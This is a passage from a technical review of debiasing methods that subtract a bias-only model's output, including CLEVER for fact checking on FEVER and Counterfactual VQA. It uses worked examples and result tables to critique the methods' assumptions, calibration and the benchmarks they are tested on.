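The derivation uses logarithms, but Xu and colleagues subtract probabilities. With two labels and a subtraction strength of 1, as in the electric chair example, both methods pick the label whose probability is higher under the full model than under the bias-only model. This is because a label's log-odds, log(x / (1 − x)), always rise with its probability x.

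The rule also shows when the correction reduces accuracy on ordinary test data. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for two equally common labels, the corrected answer differs from the label most likely to be correct under the training distribution exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the accurate full model does. Subtracting a more confident bias-only model therefore changes more answers that were likely to be right.

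With three labels, the two kinds of subtraction can disagree:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Bias-only model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Difference of probabilities | −0.10 | **+0.09** | +0.01 |
| Difference of natural logs | −0.15 | +0.27 | **+0.69** |

Subtracting probabilities selects label 2, whose probability is nine percentage points higher in the full model than in the bias-only model, while subtracting log probabilities selects label 3, whose probability is twice as high. Converting the log scores back into probabilities gives label 3 a 48% chance, compared with 2% in the full model.

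If both models are accurate, the labels are equally common in the test set, and the shortcut doesn't work there, label 3 is the best answer. But this depends on the difference between 0.02 and 0.01, which classifiers seldom estimate well. If the bias-only model had given label 3 a probability of 0.02 and label 2 a probability of 0.28, label 2 would have scored highest on both scales. Subtracting probabilities has no comparable derivation, but it is less sensitive to such errors here because no label's score can exceed the probability the full model gives it.

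Some published methods that subtract logits also differ from the derivation. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, analyse one that scores each word as (1 + α) · F − α · B, where B is the same model's output for a noisy version of the picture. They rewrite this as the full model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on F − B. Dividing the score by 1 + α doesn't change which word scores highest, so for choosing the top word the method equals ordinary subtraction at a strength of α / (1 + α). At α = 1 the strength is only one half, so part of the shortcut's contribution remains even with accurate probabilities.

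### Dependence between the shortcut and the rest

When b and m are dependent given the label, the subtraction no longer produces p(y | m). As the table of test sets shows, the result of the subtraction can still be the best predictor if p(m | y, b) stays the same, but it goes wrong when the dependence changes.

Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding artificial marks to MNLI. In 80% of the training examples, they began the hypothesis with a mark that indicated the correct label nine times out of ten, and ended it with a "0". In the other 20%, the opening mark was random and the hypothesis ended with a "1". The ending showed whether the opening mark was reliable, but their bias-only model was given only the opening mark. They used that model in a training loss, where the best solution for the main classifier is the same quotient, p(y | b, m) / p(y | b).

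Across the whole training set, the opening mark indicates the correct label about 79% of the time. When the ending is "1", an accurate full model doesn't use the mark, but the correction still lowers the probability of the label the mark indicates. If the sentences gave no other clue, that probability would fall from 33% to about 6%. When the ending is "0", the mark is right 90% of the time and the correction is too weak, so the label's probability would still be about 55%.

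The trained classifier made a milder form of the expected error, because it could also use the sentences. When the ending was "1", it gave the label named by the mark an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give 33%. Its accuracy on test data with random marks was 71.85%, seven percentage points below that of a classifier trained with random marks. In a simpler version without the telltale ending, the gap was under three points.

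### Inaccurate probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives a label 80% probability, that label should be correct 80% of the time. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that logit adjustment gives unbiased predictions only if the unadjusted model is calibrated on the training distribution. Subtracting a bias-only model requires both the main model and the bias-only model to be calibrated.

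In the earlier example, the bias-only model should give claims containing "did not" an 80% probability of being false. If it gives 95%, the subtraction divides the odds by 19 instead of 4, an overcorrection by a factor of almost five. If the full model is overconfident, the correction is too small relative to its logits. If overconfidence multiplies both models' logits by the same factor, the ranking after plain subtraction doesn't change.

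Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two equally common labels, debiasing gets worse as the bias-only model's calibration error rises above a certain threshold. The threshold is lower when the true label is uncertain even without the shortcut. On FEVER, they found that recalibrating a claim-only model reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 7.11 to 1.73 percentage points.

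Using the recalibrated model in a training loss raised accuracy on FEVER Symmetric from 62.0% to 65.9%, compared with 56.5% without debiasing. Calibration may not explain all of this gain, since this form of recalibration also made the bias-only models more accurate. A simpler form, which never changes a model's top answer, reduced the gap only to 6.23 points and raised accuracy to 63.3%. Improvements in image classification were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that calibration errors do less harm there because there is less doubt about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another.

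### Nothing left to recover

If the full model has learned only the shortcut, its output is p(y | b), the same as the bias-only model's, so the difference is zero for every label. The corrected model then always picks the most common label if the prior term is included. Without that term, small random differences between the two networks determine its prediction.

A network can come close to this on Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* reports that when the colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, an ordinary network still read 77.8% of the digits correctly on test images whose colour never matched. When the colour matched in 99.9% of the training images, accuracy on those test images fell to 10.4%, although the network scored 99.8% when the colours matched as in training. Maps of which pixels influenced its answers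 showed that it relied mainly on the background.

A network with low accuracy may still have learned something about shapes. With a 99.9% match, the colour alone gives odds of about 9,000 to 1 for its matching digit over any other single digit, so the network could have followed the colour almost every time anyway. Subtraction would recover information about shape only if the network had learned it. The training images did contain enough of this information for the same kind of network to reach 68.4% accuracy on the mismatched images when it was trained with a penalty for agreeing with a bias-only model.

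### A full model that already ignores the shortcut

Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a full model that ignores the shortcut gives the correct one a probability of 0.7. The bias-only model gives it 0.9. Because 0.7 is less than 0.9, the wrong label scores higher after subtraction. If we subtract log probabilities and renormalize, the correct label's probability falls to 0.21.

The subtraction fails here because the full model outputs p(y | m), while the derivation assumes that it outputs p(y | b, m). If the independence assumption holds, a full model that fully used the shortcut would have multiplied odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 9 to 1 and given the label a probability of 95%. The subtraction would then have returned it to 70%. If a model has already been debiased in training, the subtraction therefore corrects it a second time and biases it in the opposite direction.

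Partial reliance on the shortcut can be treated in the same way. Write L(m) and L(b) for the log-odds of a label given each part alone, and suppose the full model's log-odds are L(m) + λ · L(b). At a strength of 1, the subtraction leaves

L(m) − (1 − λ) · L(b).

The result is correct only when λ is 1. If λ is smaller, the shortcut counts against the label it used to favour, and if λ is larger, some of the original bias remains. The right subtraction strength in this simple case is λ, which is one reason to tune the strength.

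A model that ignores the shortcut can be perfectly calibrated on average, because p(y | m) is a true probability, so an ordinary calibration check won't reveal the problem. The error appears only within groups that share a shortcut. In the example, among held-out cases where the full model gives a label probability 0.7 and the bias-only model gives it 0.9, the label would be right about 95% of the time. This check needs only labelled data from the training distribution, not a shifted test set.

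*Prior2Posterior* (2024) deals with a similar mismatch in logit adjustment. It argues that the prior a network learns can differ from the label frequencies in its training data. It estimates the learned prior from the network's predictions and then subtracts it.

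## How well does it work when the two models are trained separately?

Subtraction gives correct probabilities only if the full model relies on the shortcut about as much as the bias-only model does. Training the two models separately doesn't ensure this, so experiments are needed to show whether they come close enough. The main experiment in fact checking is by Xu and colleagues, whose method, CLEVER, beat plain BERT on all three of their main test sets. However, a good score is much stronger evidence on some of those sets than on others.

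### The CLEVER experiment

Both models are copies of BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT. Xu and colleagues trained them on 142,420 FEVER examples, of which 100,570 were labelled SUPPORTS and 41,850 REFUTES. The training loss is the sum of the two models' losses, but because the models share no weights, this is the same as training each one alone. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. They ran everything five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

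The paper mentions a coefficient for the subtraction strength but leaves it out of the formula and gives no value for it. The worked examples, including the one about the electric chair, are consistent with a strength of 1.

The other methods in the table all change how the model is trained. CrossAug adds negated claims and altered evidence to the training data. Reweighting gives more weight to claims whose wording points to the wrong label. Product of experts uses a claim-only model in the loss and drops it at test time. Its last version recalibrates the claim-only model before using it.

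| Accuracy (%) | Symmetric | Hard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 72.08 | 78.05 | 61.93 |
| CrossAug | 78.88 | 82.19 | 61.72 |
| Reweighting | 73.39 | 78.43 | 64.52 |
| Product of experts | 76.43 | 80.51 | 67.21 |
| Product of experts, recalibrated | 78.55 | 82.31 | 66.98 |
| CLEVER | 84.73 | 90.17 | 68.34 |

CLEVER gains 12.7, 12.1 and 6.4 percentage points over plain BERT. The paper lists the relative gains, which are 17.55%, 15.53% and 10.35%. CLEVER beats the best rival by 5.9 points on Symmetric and 7.9 on Hard. On Adversarial it beats product of experts by 1.1 points, or about nine claims out of 766. Product of experts had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across seeds there, so the two are practically tied.

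These figures aren't comparable with those in other papers. In the repository for their dataset, Schuster, Shah and colleagues report that plain BERT averages 57.46% on the newly written Symmetric pairs, almost 15 points below the baseline here. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues left the NOT ENOUGH INFO examples out of training. That label is always wrong on this test, and a model trained without it can't lose points by predicting it. If that is the explanation, dropping the label raised accuracy more than the subtraction did.

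Xu and colleagues ran three further tests and reported the results only as bar charts. On claims that may need several pieces of evidence, CLEVER was about seven points ahead of recalibrated product of experts. It also came first on MultiFC, a collection of real claims about politics, sport and entertainment, whose ratings they merged into two labels. They suspect that MultiFC has stronger shortcuts because names, as well as phrasing, can hint at the label. For example, a claim that mentions Donald Trump is often false. In the third test, they replaced BERT with KernelGAT, a fact-checking model that arranges the evidence as a graph, and the subtraction improved its accuracy on all three main test sets.

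### Hard is partly circular

FEVER's development set, the ordinary held-out data, has 16,664 examples with the two labels. Hard consists of the 3,317 that a claim-only model gets wrong. Because there are only two labels, a program that runs the claim-only model and gives the opposite answer scores 100% on Hard without reading any evidence. The claims in Hard therefore still reveal the labels, although Xu and colleagues call the set unbiased because, they argue, its claims offer no working shortcut.

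Subtraction is a softer form of that program. Suppose we use the same claim-only model to filter the examples and to subtract, and let F and B be the probabilities that the full model and the claim-only model give to the correct label. B is below 0.5 on every example in Hard. At a strength of 1, subtraction gives the correct answer whenever F is greater than B. That is always true when the full model is right, because F is then above 0.5, and it can also be true when the full model is wrong. Subtraction can therefore raise accuracy on Hard but can't lower it.

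Subtraction would raise the score on Hard even if the full model never used the evidence. Suppose the full model were a second claim-only network, trained with a different seed. Hard contains exactly the examples the first network got wrong, and the two networks would usually make the same mistakes, so the second would also do badly on Hard. But it would tend to be less wrong than the first on these examples. By symmetry, F would exceed B in at least half of them, so subtraction would lift the score to 50% or more.

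Xu and colleagues don't say which claim-only model they used as the filter, so it is unclear whether they also subtracted that same model. They give a single fixed size for Hard but average over five runs, so most runs probably subtracted a different network from the one used to select the examples. In that case the guarantee becomes a strong tendency, since networks trained on the same claims make the same predictions for most of them.

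Hard is also imbalanced, with 2,638 of its 3,317 examples labelled REFUTES. Always answering REFUTES would therefore score 79.5%, better than plain BERT. CLEVER scores well above that, at 90.17%, but part of its gain may come from removing a preference for the more common training label. About 71% of the training examples are labelled SUPPORTS, against 48% of the development set. Judging from the sizes of the sets, the filtering model got 91% of the SUPPORTS claims right but only 70% of the REFUTES claims, so it had learned to favour SUPPORTS. Subtracting such a model removes that preference along with any effect of phrases like "did not". The comparison doesn't include logit adjustment, which corrects only for label frequencies. It would have been a useful control because it would remove the preference without a claim-only model.

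The multi-hop and MultiFC tests use sets filtered the same way, so they have the same weakness. Always answering REFUTES would score 78% on the multi-hop set and 63% on the MultiFC set.

### Symmetric is fairer, but not quite neutral

The Symmetric dataset consists of groups of four claim-evidence pairs. Each group has an original claim and a newly written one, each with its own evidence, and pairs both claims with both pieces of evidence. In one group from Schuster and colleagues, the claims are that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers and that he did.

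The claim-only model gives a claim the same output whichever evidence comes with it, so subtraction at a strength of 1 only moves the cutoff for that claim from 50% to the claim-only model's own probability. Suppose the full model gives a "did not" claim a 40% chance of being supported when the evidence supports it and 5% when the evidence refutes it. With a cutoff of 50%, it gets one of the two right. If the claim-only model gives the claim 17%, the cutoff moves to 17% and both answers are right. A full model that ignored the evidence would give the same probability both times and get exactly one right at any cutoff. A gain from subtraction on complete groups therefore shows that the full model's output already depended on the evidence and that its preference for one label had hidden this.

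The set used to test CLEVER has incomplete groups. Schuster and colleagues started from 99 SUPPORTS pairs and 140 REFUTES pairs and expanded each into a group of four, for a total of 956 pairs. Xu and colleagues list 717 pairs, 379 SUPPORTS and 338 REFUTES, which is exactly what remains without the 239 originals. Every newly written claim still appears with both labels, but each original claim appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. In a third of the pairs, the shortcut therefore predicts the wrong label more often than not.

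The effect is much milder than in Hard. If a claim-only model gets 80% of the original claims right, about its rate on the development set, it would score 40% on the 717 pairs, and reversing its answers would give 60%. CLEVER could not reach 84.73% without the evidence. Two human annotators agreed with the labels on 94% of a sample from the full set. The size of the gain is less certain, because Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 91 pairs gained are among the 239 where a reversed shortcut helps.

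Schuster and colleagues explain in the repository that a later release of Symmetric has 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing. One could choose the subtraction strength on the tuning pairs and measure accuracy on the test pairs.

### What Adversarial adds

Adversarial comes from a competition in which teams wrote claims to break systems trained on FEVER (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021, *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*). Some such attacks exploit known shortcuts in the dataset. Others blend facts from several sources into a plausible falsehood, or use claims that are ambiguous or need several steps of reasoning, according to a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*.

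Adversarial avoids the circularity of Hard because its claims weren't selected with a claim-only model. But it also tests much that subtraction can't fix. Subtraction moves the cutoff for a claim, which doesn't help if the full model has processed the evidence incorrectly. This may be why CLEVER's gain is only half as large on Adversarial.

Using a larger model and better training data helps more than subtracting a bias-only model. The 2021 study trained two sizes of ALBERT, a variant of BERT, on FEVER with no debiasing. The small one scored 62.01% on Adversarial and the large one 72.58%, which is already higher than CLEVER's score. Adding training examples from the new VitaminC dataset, in which two nearly identical pieces of evidence give the same claim opposite labels, raised the large model's score to 80.94%. Its accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell slightly, from 96.47% to 96.05%.

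### The price on ordinary claims

The main CLEVER results don't include accuracy on the ordinary development set. This is a serious gap, because subtraction can hurt only on examples outside Hard. The claim-only model is right on all 13,347 of those development examples, so subtracting that same model at a strength of 1 corrects none of the full model's errors and makes some of its correct answers wrong.

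Subtracting the bias-only model gains about 402 correct answers on Hard. Accuracy on the whole development set would fall if the subtraction spoiled more than 3% of the remaining answers.

A year later, another group (Zhang, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) supplied the missing number in *Causal Walk*, where they ran CLEVER as a baseline for their own method. They also tested it on PolitiHop, a set of political claims that need several pieces of evidence.

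| Accuracy (%) | Plain BERT | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER development set | 82.14 | 78.68 |
| FEVER, claims with more than two pieces of evidence | 86.32 | 82.50 |
| Adversarial FEVER | 59.08 | 59.85 |
| Adversarial FEVER, more than two pieces of evidence | 62.12 | 64.36 |
| PolitiHop | 76.00 | 76.00 |
| PolitiHop, adversarial version | 74.50 | 76.00 |
| PolitiHop with misleading evidence added | 71.50 | 73.00 |

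In the rerun, CLEVER lost 3.5 points on ordinary claims and gained 0.8 on adversarial ones, compared with a gain of 6.4 in the original study. The rerun isn't an exact replication, because it trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of three, with smaller batches and longer inputs. It also gives single scores with no spread across seeds. Zhang and colleagues write that CLEVER is "significantly better" than the non-causal models on adversarial FEVER, but the best of those models scored 59.39%, less than half a point behind.

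A loss on ordinary claims is expected in theory, because the shortcut still works there. The loss would be acceptable if the gain on other claims were as large as the original paper reported. Given the rerun's results, the gain doesn't justify the loss unless most claims are expected to be adversarial.

A claim-only model also can't capture bias in the evidence. In PolitiHop's training set, one evidence sentence, which begins "The post was flagged as part", occurs 85 times, mostly in examples labelled REFUTES. Xu and colleagues had assumed that evidence contains no obvious bias, which may be reasonable for FEVER but isn't for PolitiHop. Zhang and colleagues made a symmetric version of PolitiHop using GPT-4 and tested CLEVER on it with a graph network in place of BERT. CLEVER scored 52.05%, against 51.17% for an ordinary graph-based model and 57.02% for their own method.

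### When there is no shortcut to remove

Xu and colleagues sort CLEVER's mistakes into two kinds but don't count them. In one kind, the claim's wording contains no visible shortcut to the label, as in "Scandinavia includes the remote Norwegian islands of Svalbard and Jan Mayen." The claim-only output therefore doesn't represent a bias, and they write that subtracting it removes useful information about the claim.

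The cutoff for such a claim comes from something else, such as what BERT learned about Norway from Wikipedia. A correct answer is lost whenever the full model is even slightly less confident in it than the claim-only model. Xu and colleagues suggest treating claims differently according to how biased they are, but leave this to future work. It would require a way to tell a shortcut from knowledge, which the claim-only probability alone doesn't provide.

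The other kind of mistake involves arithmetic or several steps of reasoning. The full model makes these mistakes because it lacks the necessary ability, and correcting its output can't provide that ability.

One of the paper's two successful examples also supports subtraction less than it seems to. The claim is that the developer Gray Matter Interactive Studios was founded after 2000, and the evidence gives the date as 1994. CLEVER gets this right, while product of experts and CrossAug get it wrong. But the full model had already given REFUTES a probability of 0.76 before any subtraction. The example shows that debiasing during training can introduce an error where plain BERT was right.

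### Fact checking with large language models

CLEVER is hard to apply to many commercial large language models. Counterfactual subtraction needs the model's logits, which many providers don't release, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Prompting*. Their alternative uses only prompts. It samples several chains of reasoning, groups similar ones and takes a weighted vote. With Llama 3, it raised accuracy over plain prompting from 90.0% to 95.4% on ordinary fact-checking examples and from 76.0% to 82.3% on adversarial ones. They didn't test subtraction, so these results don't show which method works better.

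A deeper problem is that a prompted language model hasn't been trained on FEVER's labels, so its verdict on a bare claim depends largely on its stored knowledge. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims with no evidence. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half and reached a verdict on the rest. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model tested beat chance from the claim alone on three datasets, and attributes this to stored knowledge. Adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by up to 20 points. Subtracting such a model's claim-only verdict would mostly produce errors like the Svalbard one.

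Subtracting a separately trained bias-only model may still make sense when the evidence should overrule memory. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A model that memorized the old answer needs to follow the updated page instead. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) shows a similar problem by keeping FEVER claims fixed and swapping the evidence. Classifiers with access to the claim reached about 84% accuracy, but they tended to keep the original answer after the swap.

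Subtracting a claim-only model makes a fact-checker rely more on its evidence, so the evidence needs to be good. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine systems on four datasets and used claim-only models to look for shortcuts. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts, a claim-only model came first with 61.8% accuracy, ahead of language models that read retrieved evidence and two leading systems from a fact-checking competition. Retrieved passages lowered the language models' accuracy on this dataset, while replacing them with the correct passages raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models. With evidence that poor, removing the claim's contribution would leave the verdict dependent on whatever the search returned, even though the strong shortcuts that Usmanova and colleagues suspect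 in ClimateCheck seem to make it a natural place for subtraction.

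## What changes when the bias branch is trained inside the full model?

Xu and colleagues train their two fact-checking classifiers separately and subtract one output from the other at inference. Counterfactual VQA, the method of Niu and colleagues, instead makes the question-only model a branch of the full model and trains everything together. That branch can then learn the shortcut, so the rest of the network doesn't have to. The subtracted output also comes from the full network, with a constant in place of each of the other branches.

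### Three branches and one score

The network chooses among about 3,000 candidate answers, and each answer gets three scores. The question branch reads only the question and produces zq, the image branch sees only the picture and produces zv, and the joint branch uses both and produces zk. A *fusion function* h then combines the three numbers into one. Niu and colleagues tried two, where σ is the sigmoid function:

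- Sum fusion: h = log σ(zq + zv + zk)
- Harmonic fusion: h = log(P / (1 + P)), where P = σ(zq) · σ(zv) · σ(zk)

The procedure is:

1. Train all three branches by adding up three cross-entropy losses, which penalise a low probability for the correct answer. One applies to the fused score, one to zq alone and one to zv alone.
2. During the same training, fit a constant c that stands for the score of an absent input. It is the same number for every answer. A separate loss adjusts only c, so that the probabilities from h(zq, c, c) come as close as possible to those from h(zq, zv, zk).
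3. At test time, give each answer the score h(zq, zv, zk) − h(zq, c, c) and choose the highest.

The joint branch learns only through the loss on the fused score. If the question branch already gives "yellow" a high score for a question about bananas, the joint branch gains little by learning the same preference. The subtraction strength is fixed at 1, and c controls how sharply the subtracted term distinguishes between answers.

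### When the question score cancels

Suppose that fusion were plain addition, without the log-sigmoid. The score in step 3 would be

(zq + zv + zk) − (zq + 2c) = zv + zk − 2c.

The question score has disappeared, and 2c is the same for every answer. Subtracting would give exactly the same ranking as deleting the question branch after training, which is what earlier methods did. Any difference between the two therefore has to come from the log-sigmoid. With sum fusion, the score is

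log σ(zq + zv + zk) − log σ(zq + 2c).

As zq rises, the debiased score changes at the rate σ(zq + 2c) − σ(zq + zv + zk). This rate is negative if an answer's image and joint scores, zv + zk, add up to more than 2c, so a higher question score makes the answer less likely to win, while it helps the answer if they add up to less than 2c. The debiased score is close to zv + zk − 2c when the question makes the answer very unlikely. When the question strongly favours the answer, the score shrinks towards zero, whether it is positive or negative.

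Here is an invented example with c = 0, for a picture of green bananas and the question of what colour they are:

| | yellow | green | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question score zq | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Image and joint scores, zv + zk | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Fused score | −0.02 | −0.13 | −10.00 |
| Score with the constants | −0.05 | −0.69 | −6.00 |
| Difference | 0.03 | **0.57** | −4.00 |

Yellow has the highest fused score, and the subtraction corrects the answer to green. Deleting the question branch would also give green, since green would then score 2 and yellow 1.

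Now suppose the bananas are yellow, so that zv + zk is 2 for yellow and 1 for green. Deleting the branch gives the answer yellow. The subtraction leaves yellow with 0.04 and green with 0.38, so the answer is green even though the question and the picture both favor yellow.

Niu and colleagues prefer subtraction to deletion because subtraction is supposed to keep the useful context in the question. It does this when the picture adds little. If zv + zk is −2 for both "yellow" and "dog", deletion leaves them tied, while subtraction gives −0.26 and −2.00 and so ranks "yellow" higher. But subtraction does the opposite when the picture gives some support to an unsuitable answer. If there is a dog next to the green bananas and zv + zk for "dog" is 1, the final score for "dog" is 1.00, which is higher than the score for "green". Deletion would still rank "green" first.

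There are real examples of both. When Niu and colleagues ask whether something is large or small, RUBi, an earlier method that deletes its question branch, tends to answer yes or no, while counterfactual VQA answers with a size. By contrast, *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows a picture of a woman and a cat with the question "Is she eating?", and counterfactual VQA answers "cat" with very high confidence. Both groups picked examples that favour their own method, so they show only that both cases occur.

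Harmonic fusion comes much closer to deletion. The logarithm of P is a sum, so the question score's term cancels in the subtraction, and only the 1 + P in the denominator still depends on the question score. Because P is always between 0 and 1, the question score can change an answer's final score by less than log 2 (about 0.69), whereas sum fusion has no such limit.

The constant c also matters more than Niu and colleagues suggest. They argue that an extreme c in either direction leaves the bias in place. This is true of a very large positive c, which makes the subtracted term nearly zero for every answer. For a very negative c, they replace the subtracted term with a single number for all answers, but in exact arithmetic log σ(zq + 2c) approaches zq + 2c, which still differs from answer to answer. A higher question score then always lowers an answer's final score, so the correction is at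 its strongest.

### RUBi and Learned-Mixin

RUBi and Learned-Mixin, both from 2019, train a question-only model together with a joint one, then drop the question-only model at test time. Learned-Mixin comes from the paper by Clark and colleagues that supplied the Bayesian derivation. Niu and colleagues show that both methods fit their framework. RUBi multiplies the joint score zk by a mask σ(zq) computed from the question, which gives a fused score of zk · σ(zq). Learned-Mixin's fused score is log σ(zk) + g · log σ(zq), where the network learns for each example how much weight g to give the question. If zq is constant, the question term in each formula is the same for every answer, so the answers are ranked by zk. In causal terms, dropping the branch means predicting from the natural indirect effect, whereas counterfactual VQA uses the total indirect effect.

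The algebra is correct, and it suggests an easy change to RUBi. Keep the question branch at test time and subtract, which gives

zk · σ(zq) − c · σ(zq) = (zk − c) · σ(zq).

The question now acts as a weight, so a higher question score helps an answer when zk is above c and hurts it when zk is below c. Sum fusion has the reverse effect. In the green banana example, if the joint score is 1 for yellow and 2 for green and c is 0, RUBi with subtraction gives yellow 0.95 and green 1.00, so yellow almost wins because of the shortcut. With c = 3, the scores are −1.91 and −0.50, and the shortcut counts heavily against yellow. Both fusion functions use the same definition of total indirect effect, but the shortcut can affect an answer's score in opposite directions.

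On VQA-CP v2, the change raised RUBi's accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%. Accuracy rose from 68.65% to 89.90% on yes/no questions and from 20.28% to 32.39% on number questions, but fell from 43.18% to 42.01% on all other questions. The large gain on yes/no questions suggests that c is usually higher than the joint scores, because the rule works against the answers that the question favours only when c is higher.

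For Learned-Mixin, the subtraction replaces the weight g with g minus a constant. Niu and colleagues report that the best constant would add more than eight points of accuracy, but they got this figure by plotting accuracy on the test set. Their training procedure did not find that constant.

### Results on VQA-CP v2

The main experiments use VQA-CP v2, the larger of the dataset's two versions, and S-MRL, a network that combines the question with each of 36 image regions. In the deletion rows, only the joint branch produces the answer.

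| Accuracy (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL alone | 37.09 | 41.39 | 12.46 | 41.60 |
| Harmonic, branches deleted | 49.37 | 73.20 | 20.10 | 44.92 |
| Harmonic, subtraction | 51.27 | 77.80 | 20.64 | 45.76 |
| Sum, branches deleted | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| Sum, subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

The 37.09% comes from a rerun of S-MRL by Niu and colleagues; the published figure is 38.46%. Sum fusion with subtraction scores 18.0 points higher than the rerun. Training with the extra branches and then deleting them accounts for 11.2 of those points, and subtraction adds the other 6.8. With harmonic fusion, subtraction adds only 1.9 points, as one would expect if the question score nearly cancels.

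The extra training does not improve performance unless the branch is removed at inference. A later paper, *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021), reports that the jointly trained network scores 37.10% when it answers from its full fused score, practically the same as S-MRL alone.

Subtraction beat deletion in 23 of the 24 comparisons that Niu and colleagues ran, across three base networks, both fusion functions, and both versions of VQA-CP, with and without the image branch. The results also vary little between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points for the main result.

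Yes/no questions account for about 80% of the total gain over S-MRL and about 70% of the extra gain from subtraction over deletion, although the accuracies in the table imply that they make up only about 29% of the test set. Number questions hardly benefit from subtraction.

With sum fusion, as reported earlier, the wrong reference value can undo the whole gain. Harmonic fusion loses less when the constants follow the answers' training frequencies, dropping from 51.27% with a uniform constant to 46.29%, but it falls to 31.27% when each answer has its own freely learned constant. Free constants probably do badly because the fitting loss pulls the subtracted term towards the full output. With a separate constant for each answer, that term can also imitate what the image usually contributes, which the subtraction then removes.

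### A test that rewards the opposite answer

VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model relies on the picture or on remembered answer frequencies. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that it can't distinguish a model that ignores those frequencies from one that reverses them. For a given question opening, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa, so a model can do well by answering "no" where "yes" was the usual answer in training.

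They built several deliberately useless methods to prove the point. One doesn't use the picture. It counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in the training data and draws an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to its frequency. Another discards a trained network's top answer and uses its second choice. A third, closer to published methods, trains the network on questions paired with random pictures and penalises it for giving the correct answer.

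Teney and colleagues also held out 8,000 training examples to see how each method performs when the frequencies match those in training. Niu and colleagues later ran the same test on counterfactual VQA. The table combines both sets of results for UpDn, a standard network that picks out relevant objects in the picture.

| Accuracy (%) | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Held-out training data: yes/no |
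|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 |
| Random answers, frequencies inverted | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 |
| Top answer crossed out | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 44.12 |
| Random pictures, strongest penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 64.22 |
| Counterfactual VQA, harmonic | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 | 79.09 |
| Counterfactual VQA, sum | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 66.32 |

On yes/no and number questions, inverted guessing beat every published method that Teney and colleagues examined. They didn't include counterfactual VQA, which does better than inverted guessing on yes/no questions but far worse on number questions. Counterfactual VQA's 91% on yes/no questions is still weak evidence that it uses the picture, since a program that always gave the rarer answer should do better than one that draws answers at random.

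The last column is more informative. A model that has stopped using the frequencies should be about as accurate on yes/no questions that follow the old pattern as on those that follow the new one. UpDn alone is 36 points better on the old pattern because it relies on the shortcut. Counterfactual VQA with sum fusion is 25 points better on the new pattern because it overcorrects and is now biased against the answers that were common in training. S-MRL has almost the same gap, with 90.61% on the test and 66.24% on the held-out data.

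Harmonic fusion looks better by this measure and seems to come closer to removing the bias, despite its lower headline score. It scores 74.81% on the test and 79.09% on the held-out data, where it loses almost nothing compared with UpDn alone. The two groups used separate implementations and separate held-out samples, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a gap of 13 points on familiar yes/no questions is too large to dismiss.

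Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for reversal to work. The evidence for subtraction on these questions is modest. With S-MRL, sum fusion scores 45.61%, compared with 41.60% in the authors' rerun of the base network and 43.20% in its published results. With UpDn, sum fusion scores 44.97%, but different papers report 41.72%, 43.95% and 46.05% for the base network, so whether subtraction helps depends on which baseline is used.

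Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran further control experiments in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They trained a version of Learned-Mixin with an added entropy penalty, giving its main network the picture but not the question. This network scored 43.68% on VQA-CP, higher than the 39.89% of an ordinary UpDn network that gets both, and 27.18% on the balanced VQA v2 dataset. A network can't sensibly answer a question it hasn't read, so most of the VQA-CP score must come from avoiding answers that were common in training.

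Han and colleagues then strengthened the reversal with a second round of training that penalises the answers the network was most confident about in the first. Accuracy for the same version of Learned-Mixin, now with access to the question, rose from 52.73% to 58.12% on VQA-CP and fell from 56.35% to 43.29% on VQA v2. They call this kind of success "inverse language bias".

### The reply from VQA v2

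Niu and colleagues argue that their method doesn't overcorrect, citing results on VQA v2, where training and test data have the same distribution. Sum fusion with subtraction raises UpDn's accuracy from 63.48% to 63.54% but lowers S-MRL's from 63.10% to 60.94%. Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty scores 56.35%, about seven points below UpDn, and they conclude that it overcorrects.

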